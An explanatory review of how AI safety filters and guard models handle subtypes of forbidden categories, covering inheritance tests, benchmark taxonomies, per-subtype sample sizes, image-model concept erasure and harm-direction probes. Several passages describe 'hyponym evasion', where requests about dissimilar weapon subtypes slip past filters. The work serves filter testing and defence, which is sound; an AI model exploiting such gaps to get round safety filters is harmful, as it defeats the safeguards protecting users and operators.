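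Shani and colleagues tested inheritance with real properties. If a model agreed that footwear is manufactured, they asked it whether shoes and sandals are too. GPT-4 extended a property from the broad category (footwear) to the everyday one (shoes) 73% of the time, and to the narrower subtype (sandals) equally often. When it had already accepted the property for the everyday category, GPT-4 also accepted it for the subtype 85% of the time. BERT scored higher on all three measures, at 85%, 80% and 92%.

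A perfect model wouldn't necessarily score 100% here. Shani and colleagues note that birds can fly but penguins can't, so it is sometimes correct not to extend a category's property to a subtype. BERT's higher scores could mean that it applies categories more consistently or that it misses exceptions.

The made-up property "daxable" avoids this problem, because nobody knows of any exceptions to it. Rodriguez and colleagues used it to find out why models extend properties more readily to similar items. In the behavioural part of their study, a model's tendency to say yes correlated with the similarity of the two categories at 0.59 to 0.68 when the similarity measure came from human judgements, but only at 0.26 to 0.42 when it came from text.

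They then looked for the part of the models' computation that represents whether one thing is a kind of another. They did this by copying part of a model's internal activity from one question into another. Suppose a model is asked whether an orchid is a bird, and the researchers insert the relevant activity from when it was asked whether a robin is a bird. If they have found the right part, the answer should change from no to yes.

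On a balanced mix of questions, the answer changed or stayed the same as predicted 80% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. The success rate fell to between 63% and 67% when the researchers used only cases in which members of the category were dissimilar to it and non-members were similar, as bees are to birds. With the text-based measure, the rate fell less, from 86%–90% to 81%–85%. The part of the model that handles "is a kind of" therefore also responds to "is similar to", and Rodriguez and colleagues describe the two as entangled.

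If a guard model identifies weapons partly by their resemblance to typical weapons, it could miss requests about blowpipes and block requests about water pistols.

GPT-4, which Shani and colleagues queried in October 2023, is the most capable model in any of these experiments. The 2026 studies use open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The older percentages are best read as a record of how earlier models performed. A current frontier model would probably recognise nearly all of the links between everyday nouns, but that wouldn't show whether it also extends rules evenly to dissimilar subtypes.

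Testing current models for consistency would not take much effort. Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022), in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, describe tests that don't require the tester to know the correct answers. The tester asks a model whether A is a kind of B, whether B is a kind of C and whether A is a kind of C. If the model answers yes, yes and no, its answers are inconsistent, whatever A, B and C are. When Manino and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts relations between words, it did not behave transitively. With 100 terms there are 9,900 ordered pairs, and the answers allow 970,200 checks of ordered triples. As Hampton's students showed, some of the failures will reflect loose or ambiguous category words rather than a fault in the model, so someone would have to review them.

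### Knowing the category and applying the rule

A model can know that a halberd is a weapon without applying a rule about weapons to it, and it can also give the right answer without the relevant knowledge. Misra and colleagues looked at cases where models got the plain question wrong, for example by giving "can fly" a higher probability for penguins than for robins. In 41.3% of these cases, the models still gave the right answer about the wug, which depended on the same fact. They can't have reached that answer by reasoning from a fact they had shown they didn't know.

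A tester can measure the two abilities separately by asking a filter's model whether each subtype is a weapon and then, in a new conversation, sending a forbidden request about it. Suppose the test covers 100 subtypes, with one request for each. The model correctly classifies 95 as weapons, and the filter blocks the requests about 76 of those. It also blocks the requests about three of the five misclassified subtypes, perhaps because those requests sounded violent.

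| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Model says it is a weapon | 76 | 19 |
| Model says it is not a weapon | 3 | 2 |

Coverage is 79%. The filter applies the rule to 76 of the 95 subtypes that the model recognises as weapons, or 80%, which corresponds to Lin and Ng's 82.4%. It also blocks three of the five that the model doesn't recognise. If the model were taught that those five are weapons and the filter then blocked them at the same 80% rate, it would block four of them, and coverage would rise by one point. Getting the filter to apply the rule to every subtype the model already recognises would raise coverage by 19 points, to 98%.

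## Subtypes of the same category are not interchangeable

A tester who has to check a filter on 100 kinds of weapon could save a lot of work by sending questions about only ten of them. The tester could safely assume that the filter treats the other 90 the same way only if the kinds were interchangeable.

### From swords to crossbows

Since no sword is a crossbow, a filter that blocks sword questions may be responding to something that crossbows lack, such as a blade.

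Suppose a tester thinks a filter is equally likely to block questions about all weapons, only weapons with blades, or nothing at all. Before any testing, the chance that it blocks a crossbow question is one in three. If it blocks a sword question, the tester can rule out the last possibility, and the chance rises to one in two. Blocking more questions about swords or daggers doesn't change that chance, because both have blades and the filter would block them under either remaining possibility. The tester could find out which one is true by asking a single crossbow question.

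Real filters rarely follow such a neat rule, but a tester with ten questions is still more likely to find a gap by asking about ten dissimilar weapons than about ten kinds of sword. In the "daxable" experiments, models extended the made-up property more readily to similar items, so a good result for swords may carry over to daggers better than to blowpipes.

### Different rules for different weapons

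An operator could reasonably allow questions about how factories make fencing foils and forbid the same questions about landmines, even though both are weapons. A foil is a blunt, flexible sword used in a sport. A landmine can explode under whoever steps on it, even decades after a war, and most countries have joined a 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

A low refusal rate for one subtype can therefore mean that the filter misses forbidden questions or that it correctly allows permitted ones. Suppose a filter blocks 98% of questions about making landmines and 4% of questions about making foils. If the policy forbids both, the filter misses 96% of the foil questions, but if the policy allows foils, it wrongly refuses only 4% of them. The tester has to work out from the policy whether the filter should refuse each subtype, preferably before seeing any results.

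The questions about each object also have to match. If the landmine questions are about manufacture and the foil questions are about Olympic history, a difference in refusal rates could come from the object or from what the user wants to know about it.

### Where safety taxonomies put weapons

Published benchmarks seldom give results for each kind of weapon, because their taxonomies mostly divide weapons by the harm or crime involved. CatQA, a set of harmful questions, has 11 categories with five subcategories each. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the list, which puts "weapons" under illegal activity, alongside drugs and theft, and "weapon making" under physical harm, alongside self-harm and assault.

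A question about making an unlicensed gun fits under both illegal activity and physical harm. Suppose each category has five subcategories of equal size, one of them weapons, and a filter catches everything except the weapon questions. It would score 80% on each category, and a reader could not tell from either score that it had missed every weapon question.

Llama Guard 4, a 2025 successor to Meta's original guard model, also splits weapons between categories. Its model card, Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, lists weapons crimes, such as producing unlicensed firearms, under "Non-Violent Crimes", along with fraud, theft, drug crimes and hacking. Creating chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons falls under a separate category, "Indiscriminate Weapons". Firearms and nerve gas are both weapons, but they are in different categories, and no category covers weapons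 as a whole. An operator who enforces only "Indiscriminate Weapons" doesn't cover firearms, and adding "Non-Violent Crimes" to cover them also blocks requests about money laundering.

Some weapons have no obvious place in this scheme. A landmine harms people indiscriminately, but many landmines contain too little explosive to count as high-yield. The sample code on the model card includes a request about making a bomb of unspecified size, and the expected output is "unsafe" followed by the code for indiscriminate weapons. That output doesn't identify the kind of weapon, so an operator who wants to measure recall for each kind has to label the test requests by kind.

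Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that operators can also rewrite the category descriptions. They could define their categories by kind of weapon, as the safety benchmark *ALERT* (2024) does. It divides "Guns & Illegal Weapons" into firearms, chemical weapons, biological weapons, radioactive weapons and everything else. Swords, crossbows and landmines would all fall into the last group, so even this taxonomy would give no separate result for any of them.

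A policy exists to prevent harm, so it makes sense to divide its categories by harm. Llama Guard 4's categories follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and an early version appears in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024). One of the criteria for including a hazard was that countries widely recognise the activity as illegal. That version put all indiscriminate weapons in one category with a single test set. Its designers were considering tags that would let one test item belong to several categories. A tester could then label the same request "indiscriminate weapons", "nerve gas" and "manufacture", and calculate refusal rates by harm, by kind of weapon or by act.

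Categories with the same name may differ between benchmarks. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares how benchmarks rank models within each category of harm. It matches categories by label and warns that prompts under the same label might not test the same thing. If one benchmark's "weapons" prompts are about firearms and another's are about explosives, a high score on the first is poor evidence of how a model would do on the second.

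### Refusal rates by subtype

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) built *AIR-BENCH 2024*, a benchmark that does report narrow categories. They extracted risks from eight government regulations and 16 company policies and arranged them in four levels, from four broad categories to 314 narrow ones. They tested 22 models on 5,694 prompts. GPT-4o graded the answers using separate instructions for each narrow category, and its grades agreed well with human reviewers' grades (a kappa of 0.86).

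Overall refusal rates ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Models refused hate speech more consistently than any other category, but refusal rates varied a lot among its subtypes. All the models refused most requests for hate speech about age, while many had low refusal rates for hate speech about genetic information or about gender and occupation. In the self-harm category, models generally refused prompts about cutting less often than prompts about eating disorders or suicide. These are true subtypes, because cutting is a kind of self-harm and hate speech about age is a kind of hate speech.

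The gaps also varied between models. Claude 3 Haiku refused most kinds of political persuasion but not political advertisements. Gemini 1.5 Pro was better at refusing requests for medical advice than for legal advice. A list of one model's weak subtypes may therefore be wrong for another model.

Some of these differences reflect policy choices. For example, OpenAI removed military and warfare uses from the prohibited uses in its policy in January 2024, and the two newest of the four GPT-3.5 Turbo versions tested refused fewer than 10% of prompts about them. Many people also want a chatbot to answer questions about the law. The benchmark counts every refusal as a success, although Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal.

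The 22 models are long out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AIR-Bench 2024*, an online record of the results, now includes 66 models and marks the benchmark as saturated. But the case for narrow categories doesn't depend on those models. *SORRY-BENCH* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) argues for narrow categories after comparing ten earlier datasets. The datasets had about a third as many requests about self-harm as about fraud, so an overall score depended much more on how a model handled fraud.

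Xie and colleagues also object to categories such as "illegal activities" because the law varies by place and time. Hate speech can be a crime in Germany, while the US Constitution often protects it. Their benchmark has 44 narrow classes with ten requests each, and developers can ignore any class that their own policy permits. Of the more than 50 models tested, nearly all refused most requests related to harassment, but only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused to give legal advice. Averaging the two classes would combine a widely shared rule with one that most developers had apparently not adopted.

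*LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) uses a multilingual version of ALERT and gives separate scores for different kinds of weapons. The table shows the percentage of safe responses in two of its test runs.

| Kind of weapon | One run | Another run |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 66.07% | 66.96% |
| Biological | 62.44% | 82.63% |
| Radioactive | 73.29% | 88.82% |

The two runs' scores differ by 20 points on biological prompts, although the runs look about equally safe on firearm prompts. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 112 firearm, 213 biological and 161 radioactive prompts, which are large enough that a 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

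These two runs show how far siblings can diverge, but in several others all three kinds scored above 97%. A model that is strict about one kind of weapon is often strict about the rest. The same is true of broader categories. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists AIR-Bench scores for eight models in the four top-level categories. Ranking the models by content safety gives nearly the same order as ranking them by societal risks (a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical orders). A result for one subtype therefore helps show how strict a model is in general, but it is much less useful for finding the exceptions that someone looking for hyponym evasion needs to know about.

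Guard models also differ in which topics they are sensitive to. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used several of them to judge answers that language models had written using retrieved documents. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks and financial crimes, and flagged answers about chemical weapons, radiological weapons and explosives more often. WildGuard was more sensitive to hate speech and sexual harassment. Both guard models judged the same benchmark, so even if some topics produced more harmful answers, that can't explain why the two were sensitive to different topics.

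### Settings and kinds of harm

The best evidence that sibling subtypes might be interchangeable comes from *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 guard models on more than 100,000 examples based on over 150 safety policies. The examples came from eight domains, such as social media, finance and law, some of which had subdomains. Guard models that did well in one subdomain tended to do well in the others. The table gives recall for three of the models on the social media subdomains.

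| Guard model | Messaging | Community | Streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 85.1% | 88.3% | 87.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8% | 60.3% | 57.7% |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail | 27.9% | 49.9% | 34.3% |

Amazon's filter was less consistent than the other two, but the overall pattern is clear. Kang and colleagues conclude that guard models are not just overfitting to narrow categories.

However, these subdomains are groups of platforms or companies, not subtypes of a harm. "Messaging" includes Instagram and X, "Community" includes Reddit and Discord, and "Streaming" includes YouTube and Spotify. The human resources subdomains are two groups of companies, one including Microsoft and Nvidia and the other including Google and Apple. Even if we call a threat on Reddit a kind of threat, what makes it a threat would be much the same on Instagram. A sword and a crossbow, by contrast, differ in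 ways that could affect whether a filter classifies them as weapons.

A filter can have the same recall on every platform and still catch one type of harm far more often than another. Suppose it catches 95% of hate speech and 20% of impersonation, and forbidden posts on every platform are split evenly between the two. Its overall recall is then 57.5% on every platform, because it is the average of the same two unequal rates.

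The experiment found such gaps between harms on the same platform. On Instagram, the guard models averaged an F1 score of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Across the social media domain, their precision averaged 0.701 and their recall 0.479, so on average they missed more than half of the forbidden content.

Hate speech and identity misrepresentation belong to the same category only if that category is as broad as "violations of Instagram's rules". The gap may also reflect policy differences, since none of Llama Guard 4's 14 categories is about impersonation. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how evenly guard models treat the subtypes of a single harm, but it suggests that testers with limited resources should put more of them into testing different harms than different platforms.

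### How many prompts each subtype needs

If a filter misses a share m of the requests about some subtype, the chance that it catches n independent requests in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives the largest miss rate that is still plausible after a perfect result:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

AIR-Bench averages 18 prompts per narrow category, for which the formula gives a limit of about 15%. If the true miss rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would show at least one miss. A filter that catches all 18 prompts could therefore still miss about one in seven requests in that category. SORRY-Bench has ten requests per class, which raises the limit to about 26%.

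The next table gives the number of prompts needed for several limits. The last column applies them to the 48 weapon senses counted in the dictionary earlier.

| Prompts per subtype, all caught | Upper limit on the miss rate | Prompts for 48 subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 480 |
| 18 | 15% | 864 |
| 59 | 5% | 2,832 |
| 299 | 1% | 14,352 |

Testing each of AIR-Bench's 314 categories with 59 prompts would take 18,526 prompts, more than three times as many as the benchmark contains. Any misses raise the upper limit on a filter's true miss rate. If a filter catches 17 of 18 requests, its observed miss rate is under 6%, but the true rate could be as high as 24%.

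Each limit has 95% confidence on its own, but the confidence that all 48 hold at once is lower. A simple correction divides the 5% chance of error by the number of subtypes, so 0.05 in the formula becomes 0.05/48. A tester would then need 134 prompts per subtype, or 6,432 in total, to show with 95% confidence that no subtype has a miss rate above 5%.

HarmBench, another widely used benchmark, has categories of very different sizes. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) counts 100 prompts about copyright, 56 about chemical or biological harm, 25 about harassment and 22 about general harm. After a perfect result, the limits would be about 3% for copyright and 13% for general harm. The limit would be about 5% for chemical and biological harm together, but about 10% for each if the 56 prompts were split evenly.

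These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, which they aren't in AIR-Bench. Zeng and colleagues started with 1,873 basic prompts, about six per category, then had GPT-4o rewrite them in uncommon dialects or with appeals to authority. Most of the 18 prompts in a category are therefore versions of the same six or so requests. If a filter treated every version of a request alike, the 18 prompts would provide only as much evidence as six, and the limit would rise from 15% to 39%. The true figure is probably in between, because rewording changes some verdicts. SORRY-Bench has a similar problem if a tester uses its 20 rewritten versions of each request, which add 200 prompts per class but no new requests.

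The test prompts also have to be representative of what users will ask. A filter might catch every request that GPT-4o wrote about a subtype and still miss the shorter, vaguer ones that people type. If users look for wording that gets through, their requests are no longer a random sample, and no number of successful tests can reliably limit the filter's estimated miss rate.

Small tests can still find large gaps. If a filter misses half of the requests about crossbows, it has about a 0.1% chance (0.5¹⁰) of catching ten in a row. If it misses one in ten, that chance is 35%. A tester could therefore send ten requests about every subtype first, then use the remaining requests on the subtypes with misses and on those where even a low miss rate would be dangerous.

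### Reporting the worst subtype

Overall coverage can be high even when a filter misses a rare subtype. To keep common categories from dominating the result, a developer can give each category equal weight, as Meta does for Llama Guard 4. Its recall on English text averages 69% over 13 categories. But the model could reach that average while catching nothing in four categories, if it caught almost everything in the other nine. Meta's model card doesn't give the recall for the lowest category.

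Comparing models by their worst result can also change which one looks better. The next table uses AIR-Bench scores from the Future of Life Institute, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Average | Lowest of the four categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Qwen3 has a higher average than Gemini but a lower worst score. An operator who expects users to look for weak points should care about the worst score, because those users will concentrate their requests in that category. Newer models have replaced all four models. Each of these categories also combines dozens of narrower ones, whose lowest scores could be far below 0.61.

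A filter's worst subtype score can mislead too, because the more subtypes a tester includes, the more likely one is to score badly by chance. Suppose a filter's true recall is 95% for each of 48 subtypes, and the tester sends ten requests about each. The chance that at least one subtype scores 80% or lower is about 99%, so a tester who published that score as the filter's weakest point would be reporting a chance result. Retesting the lowest-scoring subtypes with new requests fixes this, because a real gap will show up again and an unlucky result usually won't.

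The worst score also depends on how finely the tester divides the category. A filter that misses every crossbow request will look terrible if crossbows are scored separately, but may look acceptable if they are grouped with 30 other items under "other weapons". Readers therefore need the lowest score, the list of subtypes and the number of prompts for each. For someone repairing a filter, a result such as "crossbows, 2 of 60 blocked" is far more useful than an average of 96%.

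## What happens to subtypes when a broad concept is changed inside a model

A developer who learns that a filter misses crossbows can add them to the filter's list or training data, or can instead change the model behind the filter so that it no longer produces anything in the forbidden category. The most direct evidence on whether such a change also affects the category's subtypes comes from image generators. Researchers can remove a concept such as "vehicle", ask for a car and check whether one appears in the picture.

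### Erasing "vehicle" and asking for a car

Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators, starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. The network's cross-attention layers link words in the prompt to regions of the picture. Concept erasure methods change the network's weights so that a chosen word no longer produces its usual picture. Some retrain the network to treat the word as if it were a different one, or as if the prompt were empty. Others calculate the new weights from a formula.

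*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) applied six such methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its benchmark, SEE, has 79 everyday objects in 11 groups called superclasses. The vehicle group consists of bicycles, cars, motorcycles, aeroplanes, buses, trains, trucks and boats. Each object has 64 prompts, one with its name alone and 63 with one to three adjectives for size, colour and material, such as "small red wooden car". Each model generated four images for each of the 5,056 prompts.

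The researchers erased a superclass from the model, then prompted the model for pictures of that superclass's subtypes. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, assigned each picture to a superclass. The table shows how often CLIP chose the erased one.

| Erased superclass | Before erasure | After erasure, lowest to highest of the six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7% | 91.6%–95.4% |
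| Furniture | 97.0% | 89.4%–97.0% |
| Animal | 92.6% | 89.7%–94.8% |
| Outdoor | 91.0% | 88.9%–93.3% |
| Food | 94.3% | 87.9%–93.8% |
| Appliance | 91.0% | 87.8%–91.0% |
| Sports | 88.3% | 81.0%–84.8% |
| Electronic | 86.0% | 78.6%–81.2% |
| Accessory | 91.7% | 75.4%–81.6% |
| Kitchen | 94.5% | 58.9%–66.1% |
| Indoor | 86.0% | 57.4%–62.2% |

Even the most effective method removed vehicles from only about 4% of pictures. With four of the six methods, animals appeared slightly more often after the erasure than before. Yet the erasures did affect the category words themselves. In one published example, the edited models drew no food when prompted with "food", but all of them drew a pizza when prompted with "a large pizza".

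The paper gives the number of superclasses that stayed above 80% as six in its introduction and eight in its results section. The figures above support seven, because "electronic" and "accessory" fall above or below 80% depending on the method. The drop from the unedited model is more informative than this count. "Electronic" ended near 80% mainly because it started at 86%, and it lost only 5 to 7 points, while "kitchen" lost 28 to 36.

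Some of these superclasses aren't hypernyms. "A car is a kind of vehicle" makes sense, but "a fork is a kind of kitchen" and "a vase is a kind of indoor" do not. Six of the 11 labels fit the "kind of" pattern reasonably well: vehicle, furniture, animal, food, appliance and accessory. All but accessory stayed above 87% under every method. The two largest drops were for "kitchen" and "indoor", which describe places. Erasing "kitchen" may have removed the kitchen from behind the fork, which would make CLIP less likely to choose "kitchen" even if the fork was still there. So the erasures that seem to have worked best may be weak evidence about subtypes.

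The failures probably happen because an erasure method starts from a word, and the prompt for a car doesn't contain the word "vehicle". The generator learned to draw cars from pictures with captions about cars, so it can draw one without using the concept of a vehicle, and blocking that concept doesn't stop it. A word filter that lists only "weapon" misses crossbows for a similar reason.

Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers erased single objects, such as "car", and then asked for versions with adjectives, such as "red car". A red car is a kind of car just as a car is a kind of vehicle, but "red car" contains the erased word. The object still appeared in 23% to 34% of pictures, compared with 93% before the erasure, and it appeared more often when the prompt was less similar to the erased word.

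### Damage to siblings

The same erasures damaged concepts that the researchers wanted to keep. After they erased a single object, the share of pictures that correctly showed other things fell from about 92% to 53–67%, depending on the method. The damage was greatest for concepts close to the erased one. With four of the methods, erasing "cup" reduced the share of correct cup pictures from 92% to 8–10%, but also that of wine glass pictures from 91% to 41–47%.

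Under hyponymy, a change to "cup" should affect every kind of cup but not wine glasses. These edits followed similarity instead. They affected a neighbouring concept and had less effect on more specific descriptions. The "daxable" experiments found a comparable mix of category and similarity effects in language models.

Erasing an object could also shift its adjective to another object. After the researchers erased "bench" from a model, it drew a wooden bird when asked for a wooden bench and a bird. Across the six methods, the erased object's adjective appeared on the other object in 52% to 61% of pictures, compared with 35% in the unedited model.

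Saha and colleagues got better results by erasing variants one after another. For couches, erasing "red couch", "large couch" and the other descriptions in turn worked better than erasing all 63 at once or erasing only "couch". In the published examples, none of the models still drew a teddy bear after this sequential erasure, although two methods still produced something like a couch.

All 63 variants contain the name of the object, so the experiment didn't test whether a category can be removed through its subtypes, such as by erasing cars, buses, trains and so on in turn to remove vehicles in general. A developer who tried this would first have to list the kinds of vehicle, and could still miss some, such as tractors.

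### Why tests with synonyms look better

Earlier studies were more optimistic, partly because they tested synonyms. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced ESD, one of the six methods. The paper used ESD to erase five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then prompted the model for the tower by name. It concluded that ESD responds to a phrase's meaning rather than its particular words.

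*MACE* (2024), which introduced another of the six, tested three synonyms for each of ten kinds of object, but not all of them are exact synonyms. "Vehicle" is broader than "automobile", and "stag", a male deer, is narrower than "deer". An average over such a list mixes synonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms, so it can't show how well an erasure reaches subtypes.

Results from later comparisons conflict even for synonyms. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that ESD and another method, UCE, still suppressed an erased object when the prompt used a synonym, though they also damaged synonyms of objects that should have been kept. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reports that ESD and MACE handle synonyms poorly.

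Measurement could explain part of the disagreement. In *Fantastic Targets*, a classifier gave the expected label to only 58.5% of the pictures the unedited model generated from synonyms. For example, it often failed to label pictures of a "trash truck" as a garbage truck. A low score after erasure is therefore only partly due to the erasure.

An edit that spreads by similarity reaches synonyms most easily. "Trash truck" and "garbage truck" mean the same thing, but "bicycle" differs a lot from "vehicle" even though a bicycle is a type of vehicle. An erasure method can therefore pass a synonym test and still leave most subtypes untouched.

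*TILDE* (2026) objects that relying on ordinary image classifiers restricts experiments to concepts the classifier has labels for, which is a poor fit for studying broad concepts. With a classifier that has a label for "garbage truck" but none for "vehicle", researchers can check whether garbage trucks are gone but can't directly check whether vehicles are.

The models in SEE are also old. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out in 2022, and versions 1.5 and 2.1, which gave similar results, belong to the same family. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) erased ten objects at once from a newer generator, Z-Image. Each object had a replacement, so a request for a cat produced a dog and one for an umbrella produced a sword. All ten erasures worked, and the model's other pictures stayed nearly as good as before. Damage to other concepts may therefore be avoidable. But the targets were specific objects such as cats and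 spoons, so the result doesn't show what would happen to cats if someone erased "animal".

### Erasing many subtypes as a group

If erasing a broad concept leaves its subtypes intact, a developer can instead erase a long list of subtypes, but this can damage the model's output for the whole category. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) used existing methods to erase more and more celebrities from Stable Diffusion. The model became worse at drawing people in general because each erasure removed some features that all people share.

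Their own method uses the hypernym to organise the work:

1. A language model sorts the concepts on the list into groups and names a hypernym for each, such as "bird" for macaws, jays and bald eagles.
2. Each group gets one small set of new weights, instead of one set per concept.
3. A separate program finds the region of a training picture that shows the macaw, and training reduces the attention that the word "macaw" pays to that region. Ordinary training continues on the rest of the picture.
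4. A constraint keeps the new weights from changing how the model responds to the hypernym.
5. A final step merges the new weights of all the groups into the model.

The constraint in step 4 relies on some linear algebra. A layer of the original network turns an input h, which represents part of the prompt, into the output Wh. With the new weights, the output becomes

o = Wh + ABh

The researchers choose B so that Bh = 0 for inputs in the main directions that represent "bird", then train only A. For those inputs, the second term is always zero, so the output stays at Wh whatever A becomes.

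Suppose each input has two numbers, (1, 0) for "bird" and (0.8, 0.6) for "macaw". If B picks out the second number, Bh is 0 for "bird" and 0.6 for "macaw". Training can then change the response to "macaw" without changing the response to "bird". "Robin", which isn't on the list, might be (0.9, 0.1), so the edit would affect it only slightly.

Tu and colleagues erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four concepts related to pornography, and measured the effect on 100 other objects and 100 other celebrities. The table compares their method with two earlier ones. Each percentage is the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised what the prompt named.

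| Measure | New method | MACE | SPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased objects (lower is better) | 4.2% | 9.2% | 65.0% |
| Erased celebrities (lower is better) | 7.5% | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Kept objects (higher is better) | 65.0% | 50.6% | 63.5% |
| Kept celebrities (higher is better) | 83.4% | 78.5% | 78.5% |

The new method had the best balance, although MACE did slightly better on erased celebrities. Erasure scores alone can be misleading, because a method can score well by damaging almost everything. A version of ESD reduced recognition of the erased objects to 1.3%, but it also reduced recognition of the kept objects to 7.6%.

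Grouping the concepts under a hypernym improved erasure only slightly. The average recognition rate for erased objects and celebrities was 5.8% with grouping and 6.0% when the researchers handled each concept separately. Grouping mainly saved storage, reducing the new weights from 28.5 megabytes to 7.1. The researchers warn that the method may be less effective when concepts have little in common.

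The method doesn't extend an erasure to unlisted subtypes, and the constraint on B is designed to limit such spread. This suits someone who wants a model to forget three bird species, since they probably want it to keep drawing robins. But a developer who wants to ban all birds would have to list robins too.

### Fifty-five kinds of harm and one direction

Language models may behave differently, because safety training teaches them to refuse many kinds of harmful request in much the same way. If these refusals depend on one internal signal for harm, changing that signal could affect all of them at once.

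Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, looked for such a signal in Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used the 55 subcategories of CatQA, which include weapons, racial hate and employment scams. For each one, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity:

f(x) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is a list of numbers that describes the activity at one point in the model, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. The further x lies in the direction defined by w, the more harmful the probe rates the text.

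The 55 directions were nearly the same. In every layer except the second-to-last, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 weight vectors. Shah and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of harm has very few dimensions.

The similarity between the probes seems to suggest that one change could cover all 55 subcategories, but much of it could come from how the researchers trained them. They trained each probe to separate ten harmful prompts on its own topic from ten harmless prompts, and they used the same harmless prompts for all 55.

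To see why this matters, suppose each probe's direction is simply the difference between two averages. Let m₀ be the average activity for the shared harmless prompts, m the average over all the harmful ones, and m + dₖ the average for subcategory k. Then

wₖ = (m − m₀) + dₖ

The term in brackets is the same for all 55 probes. It includes whatever distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and any other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as length or style. If this common term has length a and the dₖ have root-mean-square length b, the common direction accounts for at least a²/(a² + b²) of the total. This lower bound reaches 95% when a is about 4.4 times b. Probes for 55 gardening topics could pass the same test if all the gardening questions came from one dataset and the ten comparison prompts from another.

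The words that triggered the probes make this explanation more plausible. Across 300 prompts, nine of the ten words that scored highest for "weapon" in one layer were also among the ten that scored highest for "data theft" in another. These nine included "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman", which have no particular connection with weapons or stolen data.

The accuracy figures also depend heavily on the test. The probes averaged 90% on held-out data from the same sources, but each probe had only 20 prompts, and the researchers set aside a tenth of the data for testing. Each probe was therefore tested on two prompts if they split the data by prompt, or on words from prompts also used to train it if they split the data by word.

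On new data, accuracy fell to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers tested the 55 probes on 100 harmful requests and 100 school maths problems, and counted a text as harmful if any probe flagged it. In the early and late layers, the probes' errors were mostly harmful requests classified as safe, which for a filter means low recall. Maths problems differ from harmful requests in many ways besides harm, so distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic would probably be harder.

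The directions showed no sign of CatQA's hierarchy either. The researchers clustered them and compared the clusters with the 11 broad categories. The average agreement was 0.0003, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. Each probe used so few prompts that the differences between directions may have been mostly noise, in which case the result wouldn't show that the model lacks a hierarchy.

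One of the probes' false alarms resembles the kitchen knife question from the start. In a sentence about a chef sharpening "kitchen knives and other cooking weapons", a probe gave the word "weapons" a score of 0.92.

Still, the common direction somewhat affects behaviour. When the researchers shifted Llama's activity along it, the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts rose from 89% to as much as 100%, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. The success rate of an automated attack fell from 94% to 50%. In a second model, Qwen2, the same attack succeeded every time with or without the shift. So the direction probably carries information about harm in Llama, mixed with other things.

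### What is left after removing general harm

Park and colleagues avoided the shared-baseline problem by giving every harmful prompt its own harmless partner, similar in topic and wording. In one pair, the harmful prompt is about claiming someone's tax refund with a stolen ID, and the harmless one is about correctly filing for one's own refund. Subtracting the average activity for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones removes much of what the topic and phrasing contribute.

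They used 100 such pairs for each of CatQA's 11 broad categories, which gave a vector v for each category. Another 100 pairs, spread over all the categories, gave a vector for general harm. To isolate what is specific to a category, they subtracted the part of v that points in the direction of general harm:

r = v − (v · g)g

Here g is the general harm vector scaled to length 1, and r is the "category residual". For example, if general harm lies along the first axis and a category's vector is (3, 1), its general part is (3, 0) and its residual is (0, 1).

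The researchers then added each residual to a model's activity while it processed 100 harmless requests. They measured how often the model classified a request as potentially harmful and how often it refused. If only general harm affected these rates, the residuals should have had no effect.

In all three models tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, the residuals for hate and for adult content had large effects, making harmless requests seem harmful. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects, and the other five had little or none. The categories ranked similarly across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

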